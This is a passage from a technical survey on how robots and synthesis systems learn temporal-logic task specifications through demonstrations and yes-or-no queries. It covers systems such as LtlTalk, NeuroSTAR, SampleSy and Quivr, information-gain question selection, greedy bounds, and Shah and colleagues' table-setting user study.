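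In the table-laying example, the effect of the first principle depends on the order in which the person works. If the person does p then b, the principle rules out "p alone", which all four candidates already reject. If the person does b then p, it rules out "b alone", and that eliminates candidates 1 and 4. Candidate 3 rejects the demonstration, so only candidate 2 is left. If the person wanted just a bowl and added the plate out of habit, LtlTalk's assumption would have eliminated the target before the first question.

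LtlTalk then finds formulas that fit, using a solver for *optimisation modulo theories*, which satisfies strict constraints while doing as well as possible on several objectives. The strict constraints describe a well-formed formula, up to a maximum size, that accepts the demonstration and rejects the derived negative examples. One objective favours operators and propositions that resemble words in the user's sentence, using a dictionary of synonyms. Another favours small formulas. The solver returns one formula at a time, and LtlTalk blocks each one before the solver searches for the next. It blocks only that way of writing the formula, so the solver may later return an equivalent one.

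LtlTalk then uses the solver to construct a trace that satisfies exactly one of the two highest-ranked candidates, and a starting world in which the robot can perform it. The solver keeps the trace short and the world simple so the user can judge the result quickly.

Gavran and colleagues illustrate this with the command "take one red item from (7,4)". After the user's demonstration, there are four candidates:

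- pick up one red item at (7,4)
- pick up one item of any colour at (7,4)
- pick up every red item at (7,4)
- cross a wet tile, then pick up every red item at (7,4)

LtlTalk shows a world in which the only item at (7,4) is a green triangle, and the robot takes it. The user rejects this, which eliminates the formula "one item of any colour". The next world has two red items at (7,4). The robot gets there without touching water and takes one. The user accepts, which eliminates both formulas that require taking every red item and leaves the correct one.

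The second question would have been impossible in the world of the demonstration. The user's single pick satisfied "every red item", so that tile must have had only one red item. The two formulas were therefore equivalent in that world, and LtlTalk separated them by adding another red item. The same approach would work for the taxi, using a world in which the passenger can walk, if the designers had included walking among the possible events. LtlTalk can rearrange tiles and items but can't add new kinds of event.

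Once LtlTalk has settled on a formula, it adds a general rule to its grammar. It can then carry out "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without asking any questions. If the formula is wrong, LtlTalk adds a wrong rule, although users can vote it down later by choosing other interpretations.

Gavran and colleagues tested ten commands, such as "reach (4,1), but remain dry in the process", and ran each one five times with five candidates and a maximum formula size of four. LtlTalk asked 2.4 questions per run on average. The total waiting time averaged 9.6 seconds, most of it spent finding candidates. Constructing the executions took less than a second on average. The table shows how often the system found the target and what happened when the researchers removed part of the system.

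| Version | Runs that found the target, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 38 |
| Top-ranked candidate, with no questions | 15 |
| No hints from the sentence | 9 |
| No negative examples from incomplete demonstrations | 16 |

The target was among the five candidates in 38 runs, and the questions led to it in all 38. Ten of the other twelve runs could not have succeeded, because two of the commands needed a formula larger than the size limit. The researchers checked each result against a target formula they had written in advance. They report no user study, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give the right answers or whether their demonstrations follow the two principles.

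### Choosing between a language model's translations

LtlTalk used a sentence only to rank formulas. Current systems have language models write the candidates, and some then compare the candidates by which executions they accept. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) obtains four LTLf translations of each requirement by running two models at two levels of randomness. It converts the translations into DFAs, so it detects any difference in which executions they accept, however similar they sound. ClarifySTL, described earlier, instead translates its samples back into English before comparing them.

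NeuroSTAR compares each formula with all the others at once, using two automata. The first accepts the traces that only this formula accepts, and the second accepts the traces that this formula rejects but at least one other accepts. For F b in the table-laying example, the first accepts b then f and f then b, and the second accepts nothing because F b accepts every trace the other three accept. The system selects up to five traces from each automaton, chosen to cover as many of its transitions as possible. It then asks whether each trace fits the original sentence, and the models revise their formulas using the answers. The process repeats until the formulas are stable and at least two of them nearly agree.

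A language model, not a person, answers these questions. On two benchmarks from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous requirements, NeuroSTAR produced a formula equivalent to the reference in 96.4% and 100% of cases, 8 and 18 percentage points more than the best earlier system. Much of this advantage comes from the underlying models, which reached 93.4% and 97.4% when prompted once with the same examples. Across all six versions of the benchmarks, the effect of the traces and rewriting ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

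A person would be most useful for the requirements that the researchers removed. "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" doesn't specify whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1. A trace in which it does so separates the two readings, but a language model can't determine from the sentence alone which one the writer meant. Disagreements, whether from ambiguity or other causes, are also more common in real documents. The four translations were all equivalent for 86.7% of the requirements in an established benchmark, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws.

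In the driving-law study, people judged traces only after the system had finished. Saha and colleagues had found it slow and difficult to compare a formula with a legal text that averaged 273 words, so for each formula they took one shortest trace that violated it and decided whether that trace also broke the law. It did in 89 of 106 cases. This is some support for the idea that executions are easier to judge than formulas, but the judges had also written the paper. A formula that passes this test can also still be wrong about every other trace.

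The recent system closest to LtlTalk's dialogue is PICK. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LTL, regular expressions and access-control policies. A language model proposes several candidates, PICK constructs concrete cases on which they differ, and the user rates the cases. Prasad and colleagues ran a user study and report that this method works significantly better than showing users the candidate expressions, and that it settles on an answer within a few steps. The software they released with the paper handles only regular expressions.

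PICK reportedly also helps users notice when none of the candidates is right. A learner can't discover this if it only asks about traces that separate two surviving candidates, because either answer keeps one of the two. Suppose the person wants a bowl and a plate in any order but no fork, which is not among the four table-laying candidates. They reject b alone and accept b then p. Only candidate 2 survives, and it allows forks. LtlTalk failed in a similar way on "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)". Even with a larger size limit, none of its candidates was correct, and it returned a formula that fixed the order of the two pickups. To catch such a mistake, the learner also has to show executions on which the remaining candidates agree. In the table-laying example, p, b, then f would be enough, because candidate 2 accepts it and the person would not.

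## Choosing the most informative question

Ten of the table-laying robot's 16 traces satisfy some of the four candidates but not others. Each of the remaining six satisfies all four or none, so asking about it can't help to choose between them. The ten also differ in usefulness, because an answer about one trace may eliminate two candidates and an answer about another only one.

### Entropy and information gain

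To compare questions, the learner gives each candidate a *weight*, its estimate of the probability that this candidate is the target. The weights add up to 1. They may come from a rule such as the one in Shah and colleagues' 2018 paper, or from a language model's ranking. If the learner has no reason to favor any candidate, it can make the weights equal.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the learner is. For candidates with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

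H = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single remaining candidate has an entropy of 0. The *information gain* of a question is the learner's present entropy minus the entropy it expects to have after the answer.

For a membership query, let q be the total weight of the candidates that accept the trace. If the person makes no mistakes, the learner should expect a "yes" with probability q. A "yes" leaves only the accepting candidates, and their weights grow from wᵢ to wᵢ/q so that they add up to 1 again. The entropy after a "yes", multiplied by the probability of a "yes", is therefore

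−Σ wᵢ log₂(wᵢ/q) = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ + q log₂ q

where the sums run over the accepting candidates. A "no" gives the same expression for the rejecting candidates, with 1 − q in place of q. Adding the two gives H + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), and subtracting this from H leaves

information gain = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is the entropy of the answer. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, prove this for questions with any number of possible answers. As they put it informally, the best question is the one the learner knows least about. The result depends on error-free answers, because a mistake makes an answer harder to predict without making it more informative about the target.

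The gain increases as q gets closer to one half, from 0 when q is 0 or 1 to 1 bit when q is one half. So a learner that maximises information gain picks the same trace as one that tries to halve the weight of the version space. *Uncertainty sampling*, which asks about the example whose label is hardest to predict, picks that trace too. A robot can also use uncertainty sampling to decide what to perform.

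### Which trace to show first

The table gives the gain of each of the ten useful traces, first with equal weights and then with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for candidates 1 to 4. The second set might be suitable if the person said "plate, then bowl" while demonstrating, which makes candidate 3 more likely.

| Trace | Candidates that accept | Gain with equal weights (bits) | Gain with unequal weights (bits) |
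|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1, 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| b, p, f (also b, f, p and f, b, p) | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| b, p | 1, 2, 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| p, b, f (also p, f, b and f, p, b) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| b, f (also f, b) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, asking about "b" first splits the candidates two against two, and the learner always needs exactly two questions, as shown earlier. Asking about "b, p" first splits them three against one. If the answer is "no", only candidate 3 remains and the learner stops after one question. If the answer is "yes", three candidates remain. If the learner then asks about "b", candidate 2 takes two questions in total and candidates 1 and 4 take three. The average over all four candidates is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 questions.

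With the unequal weights, "b, p" splits the weight evenly, because candidate 3 alone has half of it. The same sequence now takes 1.8 questions on average, against 2 for a learner that starts with "b". But it can still take three, and a person whose target is candidate 1 or 4 would answer fewer questions if the learner started with "b".

### How few questions are possible

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so k questions can tell apart at most 2ᵏ candidates. A learner with N candidates therefore needs at least log₂ N questions, rounded up, in the worst case. The template described earlier allows 20 tasks after one demonstration of p then b, so some of those tasks must take at least five questions to identify. The average number of questions is at least the entropy of the candidates' weights. In the example with unequal weights, the entropy is 1.76 bits, so the average of 1.8 questions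 is close to the minimum.

A learner can reach these bounds only if the environment allows traces that split the remaining candidates evenly. Suppose a robot has to open a particular one of 16 drawers, and the learner doesn't know which. If the robot can open several drawers in one execution, the learner can first show a run that opens eight of them. Either answer eliminates half the candidates, so four such questions are enough. If the robot can open only one drawer per execution, each "no" eliminates a single candidate. The first question then yields just 0.34 bits, and the learner may need 15 questions.

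The same thing can happen when every example is available. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) considers m points on a circle and rules that each accept the points on one side of a straight line. One rule accepts no points, and for each point another rule accepts only that point. To be sure that the target accepts no points, a learner has to ask about all m. Averaged over all possible lines, however, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of m. Dasgupta also describes classes of rules for which even the average is at least m/8.

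### What looking one step ahead can cost

Choosing the question with the highest gain is *greedy* because it ignores how the answer will affect later questions. Planning the whole dialogue would avoid this, but finding the plan with the fewest expected questions is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

Greedy choice can go wrong when the candidates fall into several groups, each easy to search once the learner has identified it. The questions that identify the right group may eliminate less weight at first than questions that are less useful later. Dasgupta's most extreme construction has 2n + 1 candidates with very unequal weights. On average, the best plan takes fewer than three questions, while the greedy strategy takes at least n/2, which is ten when there are 41 candidates.

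Dasgupta also proved a limit on the damage. If the best plan needs Q* questions on average and the smallest weight is w_min, the greedy strategy needs at most

4 Q* ln(1/w_min)

For N equally likely candidates, greedy choice therefore needs at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best plan. This factor grows slowly with N, but the bound is too loose to predict how many questions will be needed. With 1,000 candidates the factor is about 28, so if the best plan needs ten questions, the bound allows 276. The bound is even looser when some candidates have very small weights. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe a remedy from the 1990s that raises the smallest weights to a floor before choosing questions. The factor then depends on the number of candidates rather than on the smallest weight.

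Golovin and Krause place the greedy strategy in a more general theory. They call a measure of benefit *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of a question never increases as the learner receives more answers, which is a form of diminishing returns. They show that the weight of the eliminated candidates has this property. With equal weights, if the learner asks about "b, p" first, the answer eliminates 0.375 of the total weight on average. If the learner already knows that "b" is unacceptable, the same question eliminates only 0.25 on average.

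Information gain does not have this property. In the same example, asking about "b, p" gains 0.81 bits as a first question but 1 bit after the "no", because it then separates the two remaining candidates. Dasgupta avoided entropy in his proof for this reason. His guarantee still covers a learner that maximises information gain on yes-or-no questions, since both measures rank the traces in the same order at every step.

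Golovin and Krause replaced their bound for greedy selection with a weaker one in 2017, in which the logarithm is squared, because the original proof had a flaw. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then refuted the version of the weaker bound for items with different costs. Its example has three low-cost tests and a high-cost test that always succeeds, and the aim is to get one success. Each low-cost test succeeds if at least one of two hidden events has happened. Two of these tests cover separate events, so the best plan starts with them. The third overlaps with both but looks just as good at first, and a greedy strategy that starts with it has an average cost about 15% higher. The refuted bound implied that greedy choice would be optimal in this example. A computer search found another example with a gap of 30%.

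*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a bound that still stands. For N equally likely candidates, it limits the greedy strategy's cost to 4(1 + ln(N − 1)) times the best possible. This is slightly weaker than Dasgupta's result, but it also holds when some questions cost more than others, as long as the greedy strategy divides each question's benefit by its cost. A learner could use this weighting to favour short executions over long ones.

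### Planning for the worst answer

*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that tries to identify the program a user has in mind by asking what the program should return for a given input. The system chooses its questions by a rule called *minimax branch*. For each question, it finds the answer that would leave the most weight on the remaining candidates, and it asks the question for which this weight is smallest. One example has nine candidate programs that take two numbers, x and y. For x = −1 and y = 1, four of them return −1, four return 1, and one returns 0, so any answer eliminates at least five.

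For yes-or-no questions, the larger of q and 1 − q is smallest when q is closest to one half, so minimax branch agrees with information gain. The two can differ when a question has more than two possible answers. For example, if the person gives a reason for rejecting b then f, the question has three possible answers, which leave one, one and two candidates. With equal weights, this question gains 1.5 bits, and finding the right candidate takes 1.5 questions on average. Asking about b alone gains 1 bit, and finding the right candidate always takes two questions. Both questions score the same under minimax branch because either can leave half the weight.

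The "worst case" here is the worst answer to the next question, so minimizing it doesn't limit the length of the dialogue. With the unequal weights, minimax branch also starts with "b, p" and may need three questions. To keep the longest dialogue short, a learner should count candidates instead of using their weights. It would then start with "b" and need at most two questions.

### Too many candidates to count

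These calculations require the weight of every candidate, which is infeasible for large classes. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that a realistic language for data transformations may contain up to 10²⁰ programs consistent with a single example. Like Ji and colleagues, they instead work with a random sample of the remaining programs.

SampleSy, the system from Ji and colleagues, draws programs from the version space in proportion to their weight and applies minimax branch to the sample. A solver checks whether some question has at most t sampled programs giving any one answer, and SampleSy looks for the smallest such t. It draws new samples while the user thinks, so the user never waits more than about two seconds for the next question.

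The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of candidates. Call the weight that a question leaves after its worst answer the question's cost. If each question has at most d possible answers and there are m questions to choose from, the probability that the chosen question costs more than 1 + ε times the minimum is at most

2dm exp(−nε²/2d²)

for a sample of n programs. With yes-or-no answers and 1,000 possible traces, about 2,600 samples give a 99% chance of coming within 20% of the best trace. A billion possible traces would raise this to about 5,300.

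The guarantee requires a true random sample, which not every method of finding candidates can provide. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a solver can return the highest-ranked candidates but can't easily draw them at random. LtlTalk finds its formulas with a solver and chooses each question only to separate the top two. Each answer is sure to eliminate one formula, but LtlTalk doesn't look for a question that splits the candidates evenly.

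Ji and colleagues tested SampleSy on 166 problems in program repair and text manipulation, with a program supplying correct answers. They compared it with a system that picks at random from the questions that separate at least two remaining programs. The random system needed 38.5% more questions for program repair and 13.9% more for text manipulation. SampleSy's saving is worthwhile but modest, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking any question that separates at least two programs. Some problems remained hard even with careful selection, and the longest dialogue took 18 questions.

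### Deadlines and other numbers

Candidates often differ only in a number. Suppose a robot has to reach its charger within d seconds, where d could be anything from 0 to 60. There are infinitely many candidates, so no finite series of answers can single out one, but the learner can make the range as narrow as needed. It shows the person an arrival at 30 seconds and asks whether that is acceptable. A "yes" means d is at least 30, and a "no" means d is less than 30.

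If the true deadline is 42 seconds, the learner asks about 30 (yes), 45 (no), 37.5 (yes), 41.25 (yes), 43.125 (no) and 42.1875 (no). These six answers place the deadline between 41.25 and 42.19 seconds. Each question halves the range, so six questions always reduce a 60-second range to 60/64, or 0.94 seconds. This procedure, called *bisection*, maximizes information gain when every deadline is equally likely. If the learner assigns half the probability to deadlines below 15 seconds, it should ask about 15 first instead.

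Bisection works because acceptance is *monotone* in the deadline, meaning that an execution that meets one deadline also meets every later one. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, say that a parameter has positive polarity if raising it makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it makes the formula harder to satisfy. The duration in "stay below 2 for the next p seconds" has negative polarity. Some parameters have neither polarity, such as a threshold p that one signal must exceed and another must stay below. A "no" may then leave two separate ranges, one on either side of the values it ruled out.

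With two monotone parameters, one answer can settle a rectangle of values. Suppose the person has a deadline and a speed limit, and the robot shows a run whose arrival time and top speed are each in the middle of the possible range. A "yes" means that both limits are at least this high, which leaves a quarter of the possible pairs. A "no" leaves the other three quarters, since the run may have broken either limit. This question gains only 0.81 bits. The learner can do better by testing one limit at a time, for instance by showing a slow run that arrives late. It then needs six questions per limit, or 12 in total, to reduce each range to 1/64 of its original size.

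However, the person's limits on time and speed may depend on each other. They might accept a later arrival if the robot moved gently, so the acceptable combinations would have a curved boundary. *Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, by Basset, Dang and colleagues, uses a method that can trace such a boundary. It bisects along the diagonal of the rectangle until it finds a point on the boundary. Everything earlier and slower than that point is acceptable, and everything later and faster is not. This leaves two smaller rectangles, and the method repeats the search in each. One search leaves at most half the area unsettled, three leave at most a quarter, and seven leave at most an eighth. At six questions per search, seven searches take 42 questions. In the paper a program answers them, so the number hardly matters, but few people would be willing to answer that many.

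*Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a system that avoids this by having the computer search for the numerical values. Quivr learns descriptions of behaviour in video data, such as one car closely following another. The user labels whole trajectories, and for each possible structure the program works out which values fit the labels. If a description wrongly accepts a trajectory at one threshold, it also accepts it at every looser threshold. This monotonicity lets the program discard a whole box of values at once.

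Quivr then asks about the trajectory on which the consistent descriptions split closest to half and half. Since there are infinitely many consistent descriptions, it uses one set of values for each structure and weights all structures equally. Mell and colleagues compared this with labelling random trajectories on 17 tasks, starting from 12 labelled examples and adding 25 more. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly selected trajectories and is 1 when there are none. The median score of the remaining descriptions was above 0.9 on 15 tasks with Quivr's questions and on 11 with random labelling. On three tasks involving pairs of cars, the score was 1 with Quivr's questions and below 0.3 with random labelling.

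The gap is wider than in Ji and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because random labelling can waste questions on trajectories on which every description already agrees. On one task, however, random labelling reached 0.78 and Quivr's choice only 0.18. The researchers had limited the search to small descriptions, which excluded the correct one for most tasks, and splitting wrong candidates evenly does not necessarily lead toward the right one.

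### When the most informative answer changes nothing

Information gain depends on how the weight is divided among formulas and ignores that some differences between formulas matter far more than others. Suppose the charger deadline is equally likely to be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, and the learner assigns 90% probability to the rule that the robot must stay out of the stairwell. Asking about the stairwell gains 0.47 bits, while each bisection of the deadline gains more than 0.9. The learner will therefore determine the deadline to the second before it asks about the stairwell.

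How the class of formulas is written can also distort the weights. On the table-laying robot's 16 traces, the template's 56 formulas describe only 20 different tasks. A learner that weights every formula equally gives more weight to tasks that the template can express in several ways, unless it first merges equivalent formulas.

Sometimes the robot doesn't need to identify the target specification. If it only has to lay the table once, it can repeat the demonstration without asking any questions. A learner that maximises information gain would still ask one to three.

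Now suppose there is no clean plate. The robot can put down the bowl alone, or wash a plate and then do p then b. Let the penalty be 0.2 for washing a plate and 1 for leaving an unacceptable table. With the unequal weights, the bowl alone is unacceptable with probability 0.7, which gives an expected penalty of 0.7, so the robot should wash a plate for a penalty of 0.2. The table shows how one simulated execution would change this.

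| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected cost after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.20 |
| b, p | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| b, p, f | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| b | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| p, b, f | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| b, f | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The most informative question, whether "b, p" is acceptable, has no value here because the robot should wash a plate whatever the answer. If the person rejects "b, p", the target is candidate 3, which requires a plate. If they accept it, the bowl alone is still unacceptable with probability 0.4, so washing a plate is still the best action. Asking about "b" would settle whether the bowl alone is enough, and 30% of the time the robot could skip the washing. In general, a question's value is the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer.

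This criterion requires somebody to put numbers on the costs. It is less demanding to specify only which decision the learner has to make. Tiwari and colleagues define their problem this way. The learner has to answer one fixed question about an unknown program and may stop as soon as it can, even if several programs remain. (For the rest of the paper they take the fixed question to be which program it is.) Here, the fixed question would be whether the bowl alone is enough. Asking about "b" gains 0.88 bits about that, while asking about "b, p" gains only 0.40, so the learner correctly asks about "b" without knowing any costs.

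Another drawback of expected cost is that a question can reduce it more after other answers have come in, so the greedy guarantees don't apply. At the start, asking about b then f reduces expected cost by only 0.02. After a "yes" to "b, p, f", which by itself gives no reduction, the same question reduces it by 0.067. A learner that looks only one step ahead can therefore overlook questions that help only in combination. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard assumptions about computation, some problems of this kind that lack adaptive submodularity have no efficient method that reliably comes anywhere near the best plan.

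For a learner with a fixed number of questions, Dasgupta suggests measuring how much the remaining candidates disagree, though he leaves open how best to choose questions to reduce that disagreement. With equal weights on the candidates, "b" and "b, p, f" both gain one bit. After "b", the two remaining candidates disagree on eight or four of the 16 traces, depending on the answer. After "b, p, f", they disagree on three or five. If every trace counts equally and the learner has to guess after one question, "b, p, f" therefore looks like the better choice. If the robot hardly ever handles forks, only the five traces without a fork matter much, and "b" is better because the remaining candidates disagree on at most one of those traces, compared with one or two after "b, p, f".

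## A robot that performs the execution it is least sure about

To ask the most informative question, a learner needs weights on its candidate specifications, an estimate of how likely each execution is to be acceptable, and a way to carry out the execution it picks. In 2020, Shah and colleagues combined all three on a physical robot. The robot watches two demonstrations of a task, then performs the execution whose acceptability is most uncertain and asks the person whether it was acceptable. The researchers tested the system with people who hadn't designed it, which is rare in this field.

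### Updating the belief

The robot maintains a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each formula in a finite set. Every formula follows the template from the group's 2018 paper. Shah and colleagues assume that every demonstration is acceptable and that the person never misjudges an execution.

The update rule counts clauses. An execution can make each of a formula's N clauses true or false, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, and the rule treats them all as equally likely. Only one combination satisfies the whole formula, and the other 2ᴺ − 1 violate it. After each verdict, the robot multiplies the formula's probability by one of these factors and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

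| Verdict | Formula agrees with the verdict | Formula disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | 2ᴺ | ε |
| unacceptable | 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) | ε |

Here ε is a small positive number, so a formula that conflicts with a verdict becomes very unlikely but not impossible. The rule for acceptable executions is the one from 2018, which favours formulas with more clauses. When an execution is unacceptable, formulas with fewer clauses get a slightly larger factor, 4/3 for two clauses compared with 8/7 for three. There are too many formulas to update one by one, so a program approximates the new belief by random sampling.

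The paper illustrates the method with two formulas:

- φ₁ = G ¬f ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p), with probability 0.3: no fork, and a bowl with the plate before it
- φ₂ = G ¬f ∧ F b, with probability 0.7: no fork, and a bowl

The second is candidate 4 from the earlier sections. The paper mistakenly says that any execution satisfying φ₂ also satisfies φ₁. The reverse is true, because φ₁ has an extra clause. A bowl on its own satisfies only φ₂. This is a slip of wording, as Shah and colleagues correctly call φ₁ the more restrictive formula elsewhere. The method doesn't depend on the sentence.

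Since φ₁ has one more clause, five further demonstrations of p then b would raise its probability from 30% to 93%, even if the person doesn't care about the plate. Suppose the robot instead puts down only the bowl, with ε = 0.01. If the person accepts this, the probability of φ₂ rises from 70% to 99.9%. If they reject it, the probability of φ₁ rises from 30% to 98%. Either answer leaves the robot more certain than the five demonstrations would, and moves its belief toward the right formula.

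### One machine for all the formulas

To find the bowl-only execution, the robot has to know which formulas each possible run would satisfy. Roy and Huang progress two formulas at a time, whereas Shah and colleagues progress every formula in the belief at once, so each state of the resulting machine lists what remains of all of them. The construction comes from *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), which deals with robots that have a belief about the task but cannot ask anyone about it.

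A run ends when every formula has become true, become false, or turned into a pure safety requirement such as G ¬f, which leaves nothing to do and only something to avoid. The end state then receives the reward

R = Σ P(φᵢ) rᵢ

where rᵢ is −1 if φᵢ has become false and 1 otherwise. If the formulas that accept a run have total probability q, then R = q − (1 − q), so the probability that the run is acceptable is (1 + R)/2.

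The table shows the whole machine for the two formulas. The last column gives a second reward, which the robot uses only when it asks a question.

| After the robot puts down | What remains of φ₁ | What remains of φ₂ | R | Probability acceptable | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | φ₁ | φ₂ | 0 (not an end state) | – | 0 |
| the plate | G ¬f ∧ F b | G ¬f ∧ F b | 0 (not an end state) | – | −1 |
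| the plate, then the bowl | G ¬f | G ¬f | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| the bowl without the plate | false | G ¬f | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| the fork, at any point | false | false | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When no teacher is available, the robot maximises R, a criterion called *minimum regret*. It puts down the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas. This is safe, but if φ₂ is the target, the robot will keep fetching an unnecessary plate.

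When a teacher is available, the robot chooses the end state whose R is closest to 0, because its probability of acceptance is closest to one half. The three end states have R values of 1, 0.4 and −1, so the robot chooses the one with 0.4, the bowl without the plate. This choice also maximises information gain, which is 0.88 bits.

To get the robot to the chosen end state, Shah and colleagues replace R with the reward in the last column, which is 1 for that state, 0 for any state on a path to it, and −1 everywhere else. Putting down the plate first earns −1, because both formulas then have the same remainder and no later action can distinguish them. The program combines this machine with a model of the table and uses Q-learning to find the actions with the highest total reward. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state by repeated trial. The same software can therefore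 plan both the question and the task, with a different reward for each.

The definition of an end state, taken literally, rules out some useful questions. Suppose candidate 1 is F b and candidate 2 is F b ∧ F p. Once the robot has placed only the bowl, candidate 1 is true and candidate 2 reduces to F p. Because F p is neither true, false nor a safety requirement, this state isn't an end state and the robot can't choose it. Every end state the robot can choose satisfies both formulas, so it could never ask whether the plate is required. The ordering clause in the paper's example prevents this problem, because ¬b U p becomes false as soon as the robot places the bowl first. Counting an unfinished F p as a failure when the robot stops, as Roy and Huang's end values do, would remove the restriction.

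### Questions against more demonstrations

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. The simulated world has up to five waypoints to visit and up to five threats, and the target formula determines which orders of visiting are allowed. In each run, a program drew a target at random, generated two demonstrations that satisfied it, and then continued in three ways:

- *Active*: the learner chose each execution by the rule above and received the correct label.
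- *Random*: the learner took random actions and received the correct label.
- *Batch*: the learner received further correct demonstrations instead of asking anything.

All three received the same number of additional executions, from one to six, and the researchers made 200 runs for each number. They measured the entropy of the final belief and its *similarity* to the target. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number of clauses that appear in either. The similarity of a belief to the target is the average similarity of its formulas to the target, weighted by their probabilities.

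Random executions reduced entropy more slowly than Active or Batch. Active and Batch ended with similar entropy, so the learner was about equally confident after questions and after demonstrations. But the Active beliefs were closer to the target, and the gap in median similarity widened with more executions. A learner that only watched demonstrations could become confident in the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations raise the probability of a formula that is too strict, as happens to φ₁ in the calculation above.

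*Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2020), an earlier short paper, reports a preliminary version with 200 trials and one more competing method, which built its questions by altering only the most probable formula. That method left more uncertainty than Active did, so considering the whole belief when choosing a question apparently helps. Shah's research statement, *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, reports that active learning in simulation reached near certainty about the target after eight executions, while learning from demonstrations alone struggled to match this with as many as 50.

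These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of asking people. The simulated teacher generates executions that satisfy the target but doesn't try to make them instructive. A person who knows that the robot is learning may deliberately vary the order or leave out an optional fork. In the same statement, Shah reports that human teachers trained a robot through demonstrations better than the simulated teacher did, and that the best method depends on the target. The simulated targets also came from the learner's own prior, so the learner could always represent the correct formula.

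### Twenty-seven people teach a robot

The user study used a real robot arm and five objects: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. Shah and colleagues told the participants which table setting to teach. There were two tasks:

- Task 1 required all five objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, and the fork and knife could go down at any time.
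- Task 2 required the dinner plate and then the bowl. The fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

Fifteen people taught Task 1 in person, and the study lost another three participants to hardware failures. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and a different group of six people taught each task by commanding the robot remotely and watching it on video. Eleven of the 27 participants had some experience with robots or automated systems. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three executions that the robot had chosen, watching each one to the end before judging it. The robot then performed the task three times as a test.

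| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Participants whose robot made an error in the tests | 0 | 0 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median similarity (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.73–0.94) | 0.78 (0.59–0.99) |

The robot set the table correctly in every test, even though the wrong formula ranked first for 11 of the 27 participants. The minimum-regret planner makes this possible. If the robot wrongly treats a fork as required in Task 2, it lays one, and the table is still acceptable.

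For the same reason, the perfect score is weak evidence that the questions helped. A robot that copied its first demonstration would have passed every test without asking anything. The robot wasn't succeeding by luck, since only 20 of the 120 orders in which it could place all five objects satisfy Task 1. Removing the small plate or asking for the fewest objects allowed would have made the test harder, because the robot would have had to know which parts of the demonstration were required. Shah and Shah had raised the case of a missing object as a reason for a user to distrust a robot trained from demonstrations.

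The rankings are more informative about what the robot learned. They are fairly impressive for Task 1, given how little three answers can reveal. Two demonstrations in which all five objects go down leave open whether each object is required or optional. That makes 32 possibilities, even ignoring orderings, and three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight. Much of the remaining narrowing must have come from the preference for formulas with more clauses. That preference helps in Task 1, where every object is required, and hurts in Task 2, where two are optional. This may be why the true formula ranked first for two thirds of the participants in Task 1 and one third in Task 2, although six people are too few to be sure. The restriction on end states could also have contributed, because it would prevent the robot from asking whether it may leave out the fork.

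Similarity scores need careful interpretation. If φ₁ is the target and the robot still has its initial belief of 0.3 and 0.7, the similarity is already 0.77, because the two formulas share two of three clauses. The score also depends on how the formulas are written. The formulas F b ∧ (¬b U p) and F b ∧ F p ∧ (¬b U p) accept the same traces, since "until" requires the plate, but their similarity is 0.67.

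Shah and colleagues also report their main result inconsistently. For the user study, they give an average similarity of 0.86 in the introduction, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.92, but a median of 0.83 in the results section, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.94. Both can be correct, since an average and a median can differ, but they don't explain the change. There are also two versions of the abstract. In one, they claim that active learning identifies the task to a greater degree of similarity than its competitor, and in the other only to an "equivalent or greater" degree.

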